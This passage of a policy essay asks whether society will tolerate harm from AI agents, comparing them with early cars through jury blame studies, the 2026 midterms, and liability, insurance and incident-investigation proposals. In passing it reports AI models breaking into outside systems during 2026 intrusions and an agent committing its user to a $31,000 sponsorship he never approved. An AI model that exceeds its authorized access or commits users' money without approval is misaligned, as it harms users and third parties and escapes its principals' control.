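| People could blame the driver or the pedestrian | Yes, although users often control very little |
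| The industry was organized | Yes, but it is divided over regulation |
| Insurers settled most claims privately | Contracts and refunds do this for customers, but not for outsiders |
| Most drivers had little money | Not for large developers, but often for the firms that use agents |
| Jurors drove | Few jurors will see themselves in an AI developer |
| Crashes left few records | Agents can leave detailed logs, but companies control them |

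Whether people tolerate harm from AI agents may depend most on how much they rely on them. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost half of American adults had used a generative AI chatbot by June 2026. Asking a chatbot for a recipe involves much less dependence than relying on an agent to run a warehouse, so dependence on agents may be closer to dependence on cars in 1910 than in 1930. The legal historian Willard Hurst thought that technology committed people to a course through "countless, accumulating small decisions" whose direction they hardly noticed, as Novak (2022) explains in *Willard Hurst, Technological Change, and the Transformation of American Public Law*. Hurst's example was the car, which spread cities out and left much of the economy dependent on making, selling and repairing cars. A company that replaces its buyers with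 a purchasing agent makes a decision of this kind, and may then tolerate the agent's mistakes because doing without it would be harder.

Developers' wealth is a reason to expect less tolerance of AI harm than of car deaths. A victim's lawyer has little reason to pursue a driver for more than a $25,000 insurance policy covers, but good reason to pursue a rich developer. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Hans in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, though the same jurors were suspicious of injured people who sued. The developer will often have a co-defendant, such as a small firm that used the agent, which may be no more able to pay a judgment than a driver.

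Logs should help victims too. Anthropic found its models' intrusions by searching records, some of them months old, which the police can't do after an ordinary crash. But victims can ask a court for the records only if they know about the harm.

### Whom people blame

Awad and Levine (2020), with six colleagues, asked Americans about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Some of the cars had two drivers, a main one and a backup meant to correct the main driver's mistakes, and either could be a person or a machine. In one set of crashes, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in. The average ratings below come from a study with 779 participants, reported in an early version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018). They run from 0 to 100 and combine answers about blame with answers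 about who caused the death.

| Who was driving | Rating of the person in the car | Rating of the car or its maker |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 75.7 | 36.3 |
| Person, with a machine as backup | 72.8 | 48.5 |
| Machine, with a person as backup | 70.2 | 59.5 |
| Machine alone | 32.6 | 75.6 |

A machine driving alone got as much blame as a person driving alone. When the two shared the driving, the person's blame rating was only slightly lower, but the machine's was at least 16 points lower, although it had failed to avoid the same pedestrian. This looks a lot like Elish's moral crumple zone. But when only one of the two made a mistake, participants mostly blamed whichever had made it.

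Awad and Levine warned that juries might go too easy on the makers of partly automated cars, and that regulators might have to step in, as they did with ordinary cars in the 1960s. The warning is more serious if participants rate people much higher than machines, but that gap shrank in later studies. It was about 17 points in the first two studies, 11 points when participants read realistic newspaper articles, and less than 3 points when a representative sample of 2,000 Americans read them.

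Other studies of cars have found the opposite. In a study of semi-autonomous cars described in Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*, participants put more blame on the automation and its manufacturer. *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, by Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, found that 2,647 participants blamed autonomous vehicles more than human drivers when they knew no details of the accident. Researchers also disagree about people who merely ride in driverless cars. The 396 participants in *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?* put little blame on them and a lot on manufacturers and the government. Zhai's *Not in Control, but Liable?* found that participants in China and South Korea still held riders responsible, because they expected riders to foresee what might happen. Small differences in the scenario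 seem to matter a great deal, so none of these experiments can support a confident prediction about juries.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used a scenario much closer to the intrusions of 2026. British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked into bank accounts, then rated each party's blame separately out of 100. When the user had told the system to hack the accounts, the user scored 87 and the AI 47. When the user had asked only for money and the system had chosen hacking, the user scored 50 and the AI 74. The user still scored 49 when the system had chosen both the goal and the method. Participants blamed a human more than an AI in the same position. A person who chose hacking after an AI had asked only for money scored 94, compared with 74 for the AI when the roles were reversed.

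Another experiment added a developer that had skipped security tests to the story. The developer's blame score was about 82, the user's score fell, and the AI's hardly changed. A news report that leaves out the developer may therefore lead readers to blame the user more, much as crash reports that leave out the driver favor the driver.

A court cannot collect damages from an AI system, so any blame people assign to it has to shift to another party. Nguyen and colleagues studied this shift by asking 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each juror read two stories from a set of four, which included one about an AI system that deleted a business's data, and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one story. The researchers then explained that the AI could not be legally at fault and asked the jurors to divide the fault again.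 In 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, the victim or the user ended up with a noticeably larger share. Some of this increase would occur if jurors scaled up everyone else's share proportionally, but in 27% of cases the victim or user received more than scaling would explain.

One juror first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The second time, the juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer, 45% to the user and nothing to the AI. If the victim lost $100,000 and each defendant pays only its own share, the deployer owes $30,000 under the second answer. It would have owed $55,000 if it had taken over the AI's 15%. If the user has no money, the victim will get only the deployer's $30,000. Another juror who began with the same four numbers moved the AI's whole 15% to the deployer.

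The experiment had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, so some jurors may simply have changed their minds. The researchers also made the victim partly careless in every story. If an agent breaks into an outsider's system, the outsider may have done nothing wrong, and jurors would then have less reason to move blame to them.

### The double standard for driving

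People judge drivers more gently than others who create similar risks. Walker, Tapp and Davis (2023), in *Motonormativity*, showed 2,157 British adults either statements about driving or the same statements with a few words changed. Three-quarters agreed that people shouldn't smoke in crowded places where others have to breathe the smoke, but only 17% agreed that people shouldn't drive in crowded places where others have to breathe the fumes.

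In *Windshield Bias, Car Brain, Motornormativity* (2024), Goddard repeated the experiment with 403 Americans. About 75% agreed that anyone who drives has to accept the possibility of serious injury, but only 34% agreed when the statement was about anyone who works. Swansea University's *The blind spot that stops us seeing the dangers of motoring* (2023) reports that British participants who did not drive showed much the same double standard as those who did. A juror who has never driven may therefore still go easy on a driver.

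Part of the difference could be reasonable, because the paired statements are not fully equivalent. Most smokers can step away from a crowd more easily than most commuters can give up driving, and employers have a duty to protect their workers. The gap was small for rule-breaking, with large majorities of Americans objecting both to delivery drivers who bend traffic rules and to chefs who bend health rules.

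Both surveys cover people who have lived with cars all their lives, so they don't show how quickly such attitudes form. But the same method would work for AI agents. Researchers could ask one group whether a business has to accept that employees will sometimes delete its records, and another group the same question about agents. If people became more forgiving of agents than of employees as agents spread, that would be an early sign of tolerance.

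### The AI industry in the 2026 midterms

The car industry organized nationally after winning a local vote. The AI industry organized before the 2026 midterms and then lost most of the contests that received attention. It worked mainly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they stay independent of candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that do not disclose their donors.

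The donors disagreed about how strictly to regulate AI. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

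The networks' biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety. After that the networks became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. In November, Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican whose opponent had called her "Data Center Darline," lost despite $4.8 million in support from groups linked to Leading the Future, the most they spent on a competitive race.

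On the same day, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers went against the industry. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

These results are weaker evidence about AI than they may seem. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that the side backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. But White's later count, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), attributes about $170 million of that $250 million to the cryptocurrency industry. Most Republicans in close races lost regardless of which AI network had supported them, so the Democratic landslide probably explains more of the defeats than AI does. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide people's votes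 outside some local races and ballot measures. The exit poll doesn't contradict this, because a voter can call several issues major. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives opposition to data centers a larger role in key races.

A vote against a data center is also not a vote about who should pay when an agent does harm. Residents can keep a data center out of their town and still use AI that runs elsewhere. Cincinnati's petitions for speed governors also seemed to have strong support until people had to vote on slowing their own cars. A ballot measure limiting people's use of their own agents would be a much better test of how they feel about AI.

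The most important difference from the 1920s may be that the industry is split over regulation. By early November, super PACs that favored safety rules or opposed the AI industry had spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million by those favoring light regulation, according to Gage. Norton doesn't describe any car maker paying for the campaign to limit speed. But the split may not extend to compensation, because an AI company can support government safety tests and still want contracts that cap what it owes its customers.

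Losing elections may also matter less than it seems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But motordom had its greatest successes outside elections, through its accident statistics and the Los Angeles ordinance, and AI companies already hold most of the records of what their agents do.

### How likely is tolerance?

Americans were once furious about cars, but their anger faded as more families bought them, which is one reason to expect tolerance of AI harm. Agents could spread faster than cars did because nobody has to build roads for them. Negligence law would adjust as they spread, because courts compare a defendant's conduct with what careful people normally do. If most firms let agents place orders unsupervised, a firm that does so will look reasonable.

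Courts have also relaxed liability for useful machines before. Gifford (2018) argues in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions* that liability for a new technology depends on how often and how badly it injures people, how hard claims are to prove and how useful the technology seems. Gifford says American courts replaced strict liability with negligence in the nineteenth century largely because railroads and other industries faced enormous claims and the country valued what they did. Gifford expects driverless cars to be covered by something like workers' compensation. Victims would be more certain of payment because they would not have to prove who was at fault, but nobody would have to decide whether anyone had done wrong.

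AI harm may be tolerated less than car deaths were because the defendants have less public support. Millions of motorists were also voters, jurors and legislators. The few AI companies have no such constituency, and many voters already dislike what the industry is building near them. American and European officials also acted within months of the 2026 intrusions, while Congress did not authorize federal safety standards for cars until 1966. Public suspicion will make it hard for the AI industry to persuade people that its victims should have been more careful.

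But general hostility may not help any particular victim. Someone who is angry at AI companies about electricity bills or lost jobs may have no opinion on who should pay for a deleted database. The hostility could also fade, as hostility to cars did, if agents become part of daily work.

Some tolerance of AI harm may be right. Suppose that over 100,000 orders, clerks would make 1,000 mistakes and an AI agent would make 500, and that each mistake costs a customer $200. Using the agent would save customers $100,000, so a society that banned it because of those 500 mistakes would be worse off. Waymo's injury record is a real example of an automated system causing less harm than people do. Punishing every failure harshly would also give companies a reason to hide failures that others could learn from.

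This is a good argument for using the agent, but it gives little reason to leave its victims uncompensated, because the $100,000 that the agent saves would be exactly enough to compensate the 500 customers it still harms. The argument is also weaker when one group benefits and another bears the loss, as with motorists and pedestrians, and it does not excuse a mistake that the developer could have prevented cheaply. A company that makes the argument also has to compare the agent's errors with human errors, not just say that AI is useful.

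Some of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could collect over the next few years.

| Question | Tolerance is more likely if | Tolerance is less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Do victims learn which agent harmed them? | They seldom find out | Companies have to tell them |
| Who pays in the first contested cases? | Victims and small users bear most of the loss | Developers and deployers pay close to the full loss |
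| How do people vote on limits to agents they use? | They reject limits, as Cincinnati did | They accept some inconvenience |
| Do companies fix faults that cause only small losses? | They refund customers and leave the fault | They fix the fault for everyone |

Evidence on whether agents make fewer serious mistakes than people doing the same work would help settle how much tolerance is justified, but people tolerated cars for decades without any comparable evidence.

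### Small losses and large ones

If agents cost a million people $200 each in one year through wrong orders and lost files, the total would be $200 million, but hiring a lawyer would cost each victim more than the loss. Unless the victims could sue as a group, most would accept a refund or do nothing. If one agent instead cost a hospital chain $200 million in an afternoon, the chain would sue, regulators would investigate and newspapers would name the developer.

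Societies are therefore likely to tolerate routine small losses from AI, but much less likely to tolerate a sudden large loss with an identifiable cause. In slides also titled *Motonormativity*, Walker, Tapp and Davis (2024) contrast road deaths with air travel, where planes stay on the ground until the lessons of a crash have been applied. Societies would probably respond to a fault in a widely used AI model as they do to a plane crash.

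Scattered harm can still be serious, though. Every road death is a catastrophe for a family, but Americans got used to them because they happened separately. The closest match to the car would be an AI product that killed or ruined people one at a time, in different places and with a different user to blame each time. It could do far more damage than a single disaster before anyone demanded a change.

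Public anger over a large loss would not guarantee that victims are paid either. The largest of the separate AI policies described earlier pays up to $50 million, which is 5% of a $1 billion loss. If the developer could not cover the rest, most victims would go unpaid, even if the developer had already fixed the fault.

Public tolerance is hardest to predict when a single fault does a little harm to many people at once. If an agent deleted the photographs of 100,000 families on the same day, each loss might be too small for a lawsuit, but the event would be national news. The families' chances of redress would depend partly on whether they learned about one another or the company kept their complaints separate.

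## Measures that could prevent it

Legislators, courts and insurers can still change the rules that partly determine whether the 100,000 families with deleted photographs get any redress. Americans made most of the comparable changes for cars only after they had grown used to road deaths. AI agents are new enough that the rules could change before people get used to the harm, although some changes would be expensive and others might not work.

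### An independent investigator

An outside investigator could stop AI companies from controlling the facts about their own accidents the way the car industry tried to in 1924. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face reported its break-in on July 16, 2026, five days before OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. According to Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena said that, as far as they knew, nobody had examined the incident without OpenAI's consent.

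Arnold and Llerena want a federal agency, modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify. Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the country, determine the probable cause and recommend changes, according to the board's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025). A coalition of AI policy and safety leaders also asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation of the OpenAI security breach, according to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*.

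The board's report on the Tempe crash is good evidence of what such an agency can add. The police chief had suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, but the report set out the company's failings.

According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), people investigating incidents involving AI agents would need activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools the agent used, so companies would have to keep these records. European law relies more on companies to investigate themselves. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the AI Act does not specifically require providers of AI systems to report their findings, although a code of practice sets stricter reporting rules for developers of the most powerful models.

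An investigator that can only recommend changes may be ignored. After an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the National Transportation Safety Board made 33 recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the board called the agency's responses to 11 of them unacceptable. The agency had not agreed to require a warning system that could have alerted the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before the collision. An investigator of AI accidents with the same limited powers could also be ignored. But once it had published a recommendation, a company that ignored it could hardly claim after the next accident that the danger was unforeseeable.

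Which incidents companies should have to report is also unresolved, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). No agency could investigate every mistaken grocery order. For small losses, companies could instead file yearly counts of complaints and refunds, sorted by cause. A fault that cost a million people $200 each would then be visible even if nobody sued.

### Liability for whoever can change the design

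Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. When he told the organizers he could not pay, they threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. *Acting with AI* uses the case to show how an agent can pursue an authorized goal by a method its user never approved.

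Heyneman could have given clearer instructions, but he could not redesign the agent. Its developer or deployer could have made it ask before committing money, which would have protected every other user too. If the law placed liability on whoever could have changed the design, companies would have a reason to add that step. *Acting with AI* proposes a related standard of care for developers, under which their agents should check what the user has ruled out, confirm important steps, be open about uncertainty and keep usable logs.

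The history of the collapsible steering column is a reason not to expect too much from holding companies liable for missing safeguards, because carmakers probably adopted it more in response to expected regulation than to lawsuits. A design rule could also place too little liability on users. Someone who tells an agent to win a contract by any means necessary should bear some of the cost of what it does. Courts could handle this by making the companies liable for the missing safeguard and the user liable for the reckless instruction. Dividing the loss would still require expensive expert evidence when several companies had built parts of the agent.

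Newsrooms can report on the developer as well as the user without a new law. Carro and Lagnado's experiment suggests that mentioning the developer can change how much people blame the user. A reporter covering Heyneman's case could name the company that built the agent, ask why the agent could commit money without approval, and check a month later whether it still can.

### Strict liability and damages for near misses

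Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants AI developers to be strictly liable for some of the harm their systems cause. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil explains that to prove negligence, a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution the developer failed to take, and that current law does not count deciding not to build the system as such a precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability.

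American courts could adopt this view without legislation by treating the training and deployment of unpredictable AI systems as abnormally dangerous. Even if the common-use exception came to protect businesses that use agents, it would be less likely to protect the few companies that train the most advanced models. But the doctrine covers physical harm, so it would probably not help the boiler maker that lost $2 million in profit.

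Strict liability also fails to deter disasters too large for the developer to pay for. Weil therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages after a smaller accident if the developer's conduct also risked a much larger one. Suppose that each year, careless testing creates a 1 in 10 chance of a break-in that does $5 million in damage and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion. The catastrophe has an expected cost of $100 million a year, but the developer would go bankrupt before paying for it. If courts imposed $1 billion in punitive damages after each break-in, the developer would face the same expected cost (0.1 × $1 billion) before any catastrophe happened.

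Victims who lose $5 million in a break-in have no obvious claim to an extra $1 billion in damages. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil discusses legislation that would send part of such awards to an AI safety fund.

Existing law is a larger obstacle. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and Weil acknowledges that courts have no precedent for calculating them from a disaster that did not happen. Weil therefore thinks legislators are more likely than judges to make the change. The US Supreme Court is also suspicious of punitive awards more than nine times as large as the compensation, and this one would be 200 times as large. But in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) it upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm.

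Weil concedes that the proposal would work poorly if catastrophes came without smaller accidents first. A developer might also prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. To address this, Weil would set the highest damages where precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. A jury would still have to estimate a probability that nobody knows. If the true chance of catastrophe in the example were 1 in a million, the $1 billion award would be 100 times too high.

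### A $150,000 precaution

Liability also deters too little when a company can pay only part of an ordinary judgment. Suppose a developer can spend $150,000 a year on safeguards that cut the annual chance of a $500 million loss from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The table shows how much the safeguards save the developer if it counts only its own money.

| What the developer faces | Expected cost without the safeguards | Expected cost with them | Saving | Worth $150,000? |
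|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for the full $500 million | $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
| Liability that stops at $20 million | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | No |
| Full insurance, with a premium that follows the risk | $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
| Full insurance, with the same premium either way | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | No |

The insurance rows leave out the insurer's expenses and profit. The safeguards would be worth their cost to the developer only if it faced a loss of at least $300 million ($150,000 ÷ 0.0005). Its liability might stop at $20 million because it has no more money or because a contract or statute limits what it owes. Compulsory insurance solves only the first problem.

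The required insurance cover would have to match the possible harm. Weil proposes amounts that rise with a system's dangerous capabilities. Legislators would also have to update these amounts over time, because inflation erodes a fixed amount.

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), Weil argues that insurers would also judge safety better than the private auditors Congress is considering. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require independent audits and incident reporting, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). Weil expects developers to choose and pay the auditors, which would give the auditors a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. An insurer that was too lenient would have to pay the resulting claims.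 Fire insurers had this incentive in 1894, when they backed the testing laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories.

Insurers have little experience with AI losses, but Weil notes that they covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had loss records for either. Nuclear power is only a partial precedent, though, because insurers at first refused to cover power plants and the government had to intervene.

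Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance also depends on liability. A developer that is seldom liable to strangers has little to insure, so compulsory insurance would achieve little if courts kept rejecting claims like the one against the boiler maker.

### When insurers reduce risk

Compulsory insurance did not make Massachusetts drivers noticeably safer. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tries to explain why some insurers prevent accidents while others only pay for them. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and so has a stake in the subject, but the paper includes many cases where insurers failed.

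Insurers work hardest at prevention when they cover a few large customers against enormous losses, because one inspection can protect a great deal of money. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. In the pollution research Trout cites, insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made it worse, while insurance against major spills and leaks appeared to reduce the risk. Insurers owned by their customers also tend to prevent losses better, since the customers keep the savings.

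Some insurers change ordinary drivers' behavior. Trout cites an American study in which drivers who volunteered to be monitored by their insurer became 30% safer. But these volunteers were already safer than average, so compulsory monitoring might have a smaller effect.

Trout also thinks insurers work best under clear, strict liability. If a claim depends on proving carelessness, an insurer can save money by helping its customer hide the evidence. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who concealed damaging information about breaches.

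Trout proposes requiring only the few frontier AI developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance against catastrophes named in the law. They could not use a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers, because it would have little reason to challenge its parent. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse cover much above $500 million, so the government would encourage developers to form a jointly owned insurer. If the developers did not, it would threaten to make the insurance industry create a pool.

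This plan would not help people whose agents lose their files or place wrong orders, and those are the losses a society is most likely to tolerate. Trout argues that a broad mandate, covering many businesses for up to about $100 million, would do little to reduce harm. That may be right, but such a mandate could still be worthwhile if it got victims paid, as the Massachusetts law did.

Critics also doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. Trout agrees that this would be difficult, but replies that insurers can require particular safeguards without pricing each one exactly. Cyber insurers already require customers to use a second login check. Insurers could already do the same for AI by refusing to cover a purchasing agent that can spend large sums without approval.

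### Duties on named executives

Prosecutors charged no Uber executive over Elaine Herzberg's death. A law could require each AI developer to name an executive who must personally approve its most dangerous tests. In the Anthropic intrusions, that person would have had to certify that someone had checked the internet connection. Knowingly signing a false certificate, or signing one without any check, would be an offense.

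American law already does something similar in other areas. Since 2002, chief executives of public companies have had to certify their financial reports. Earlier, a supermarket chain's president was convicted over a rat-infested food warehouse and fined only $250. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction even though he had delegated the cleaning.

Neither precedent shows that personal duties prevent accidents. Such duties may deter executives more than drivers, because an executive approving a test has time, written advice and the authority to delay it, unlike a driver who glances at a phone. But the executive might sign whatever the lawyers had prepared, or become a scapegoat for decisions made higher up. Insurance could also weaken the duty. Trout cites research by Tom Baker and Sean Griffith finding that insurers of company directors often do little to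 prevent misconduct. Legislators could bar companies from insuring these penalties.

Fear of prosecution might also lead executives to hide accidents. The law could reduce that danger by punishing concealment more severely than the original mistake and giving credit for prompt reports.

### The case against more liability

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* that the United States has already tried expanding liability to make companies compete on safety. As a result, he writes, plaintiffs sued whoever had the most money, vaccine makers left the market and towns closed public amenities. Medical malpractice premiums rose by 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s. A few victims won large awards, while many with genuine injuries got nothing.

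These costs are serious, particularly for proposals that depend on affordable insurance. But Ball concedes that nobody can say how many lives strict liability saved, so it is hard to call it a failure overall. Doctors and towns were mostly liable for negligence, which Ball suggests might be a better standard for AI, so their troubles are weak evidence against strict liability. Ball also objects that strict liability overrides contracts. That matters for customers, but not for strangers harmed by an agent, because they have no contract.

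Many scholars favor strict liability because AI is so opaque that victims can rarely prove negligence. Geistfeld (2026) replies in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could make insurance against injury much more expensive for the people the rule is meant to protect, and that they would be worse off unless the extra safety was worth more than the extra cost. This is a good reason for caution where victims are also customers, since they would pay through higher prices, but a weaker one where victims never bought the product.

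Another option is to offer companies immunity in return for audits and disclosure, which *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares with other approaches. Companies might be more open if their disclosures could not lead to lawsuits. But Weil warns that they would then do only what the immunity required, and *Geier* shows how compliance with an old standard can defeat an injured person's claim.

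Small firms could suffer most from a poorly designed insurance rule. Trout reports that insurers might charge 6–10% of the policy limit for catastrophic AI cover, so a $100 million policy would cost $6 million to $10 million a year. Most startups, unlike Google, could not afford that. Limiting the largest requirements to frontier developers and scaling the rest to a firm's activity would avoid much of this problem.

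Open models are harder to accommodate. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download and change, it cannot recall the copies or add an approval step to them. Making the developer pay for all the harm that others cause with them could end open releases, which help researchers and small businesses. A full exemption for open models would let a company escape liability for a dangerous model by publishing it. A fairer rule would hold the publisher responsible for dangers it could have found before release, and hold companies that modify the model responsible for their changes. Weil also proposes that insurers reassess a developer when it moves to open release.

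### Harm too large for anyone to pay

An AI catastrophe could cost more than any developer is able to pay. Lawfare illustrates this with the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. One response is to make every frontier developer pay a share of the damages when any of them causes a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators must after a reactor accident. This would give developers a reason to watch one another, but careful companies would have to help pay for harm caused by reckless competitors.

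*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes. Investors put up money and lose it if a specified disaster happens. Developers would pay them 10–14% a year, and less if independent assessors judged their safety practices good. Reti and Weil estimate that five developers paying $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The higher figure would just cover the loss in the worked example, but it is about 0.003% of $16 trillion. The contract would also have to define an AI disaster. Waiting for a court to decide would delay payment for years, while an automatic trigger might not cover a disaster that nobody had foreseen.

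Governments could pay victims from a public fund, as some do for vaccine injuries. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) questions whether taxpayers should bear a private company's risk when its product does not clearly serve the public as vaccination does. A fund that charged every company the same rate would also give careless companies no financial reason to improve. Trout considers such funds reasonable only alongside strict regulation.

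For the largest harms, governments therefore have to rely mainly on rules that apply before an accident. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to shut those systems down and let federal officials intervene in an emergency.

### What could start without new laws

| Measure | Possible now | Needs legislation |
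|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Companies can keep logs and publish their findings | Power to compel documents and testimony |
| Attention to design | Newsrooms can name developers and follow up on repairs | A general rule placing liability on whoever controls the design |
| Strict liability | Courts can apply it to abnormally dangerous AI development | A clear rule before the first accident |
| Damages for near misses | Courts can punish reckless conduct | Awards based on unrealized catastrophes, without proof of recklessness |
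| Insurance | Insurers can demand safeguards and adjust premiums | Compulsory cover and a ban on captives |
| Executive duties | Boards can name a responsible executive | Personal penalties |

States can also attach conditions to voluntary programs. According to StateScoop, a framework for Utah recommends that companies testing AI in the state's regulatory program should pledge to publish the findings of their incident investigations. Companies that dislike the condition can stay out, so the program may attract mainly those that were already willing to be open.
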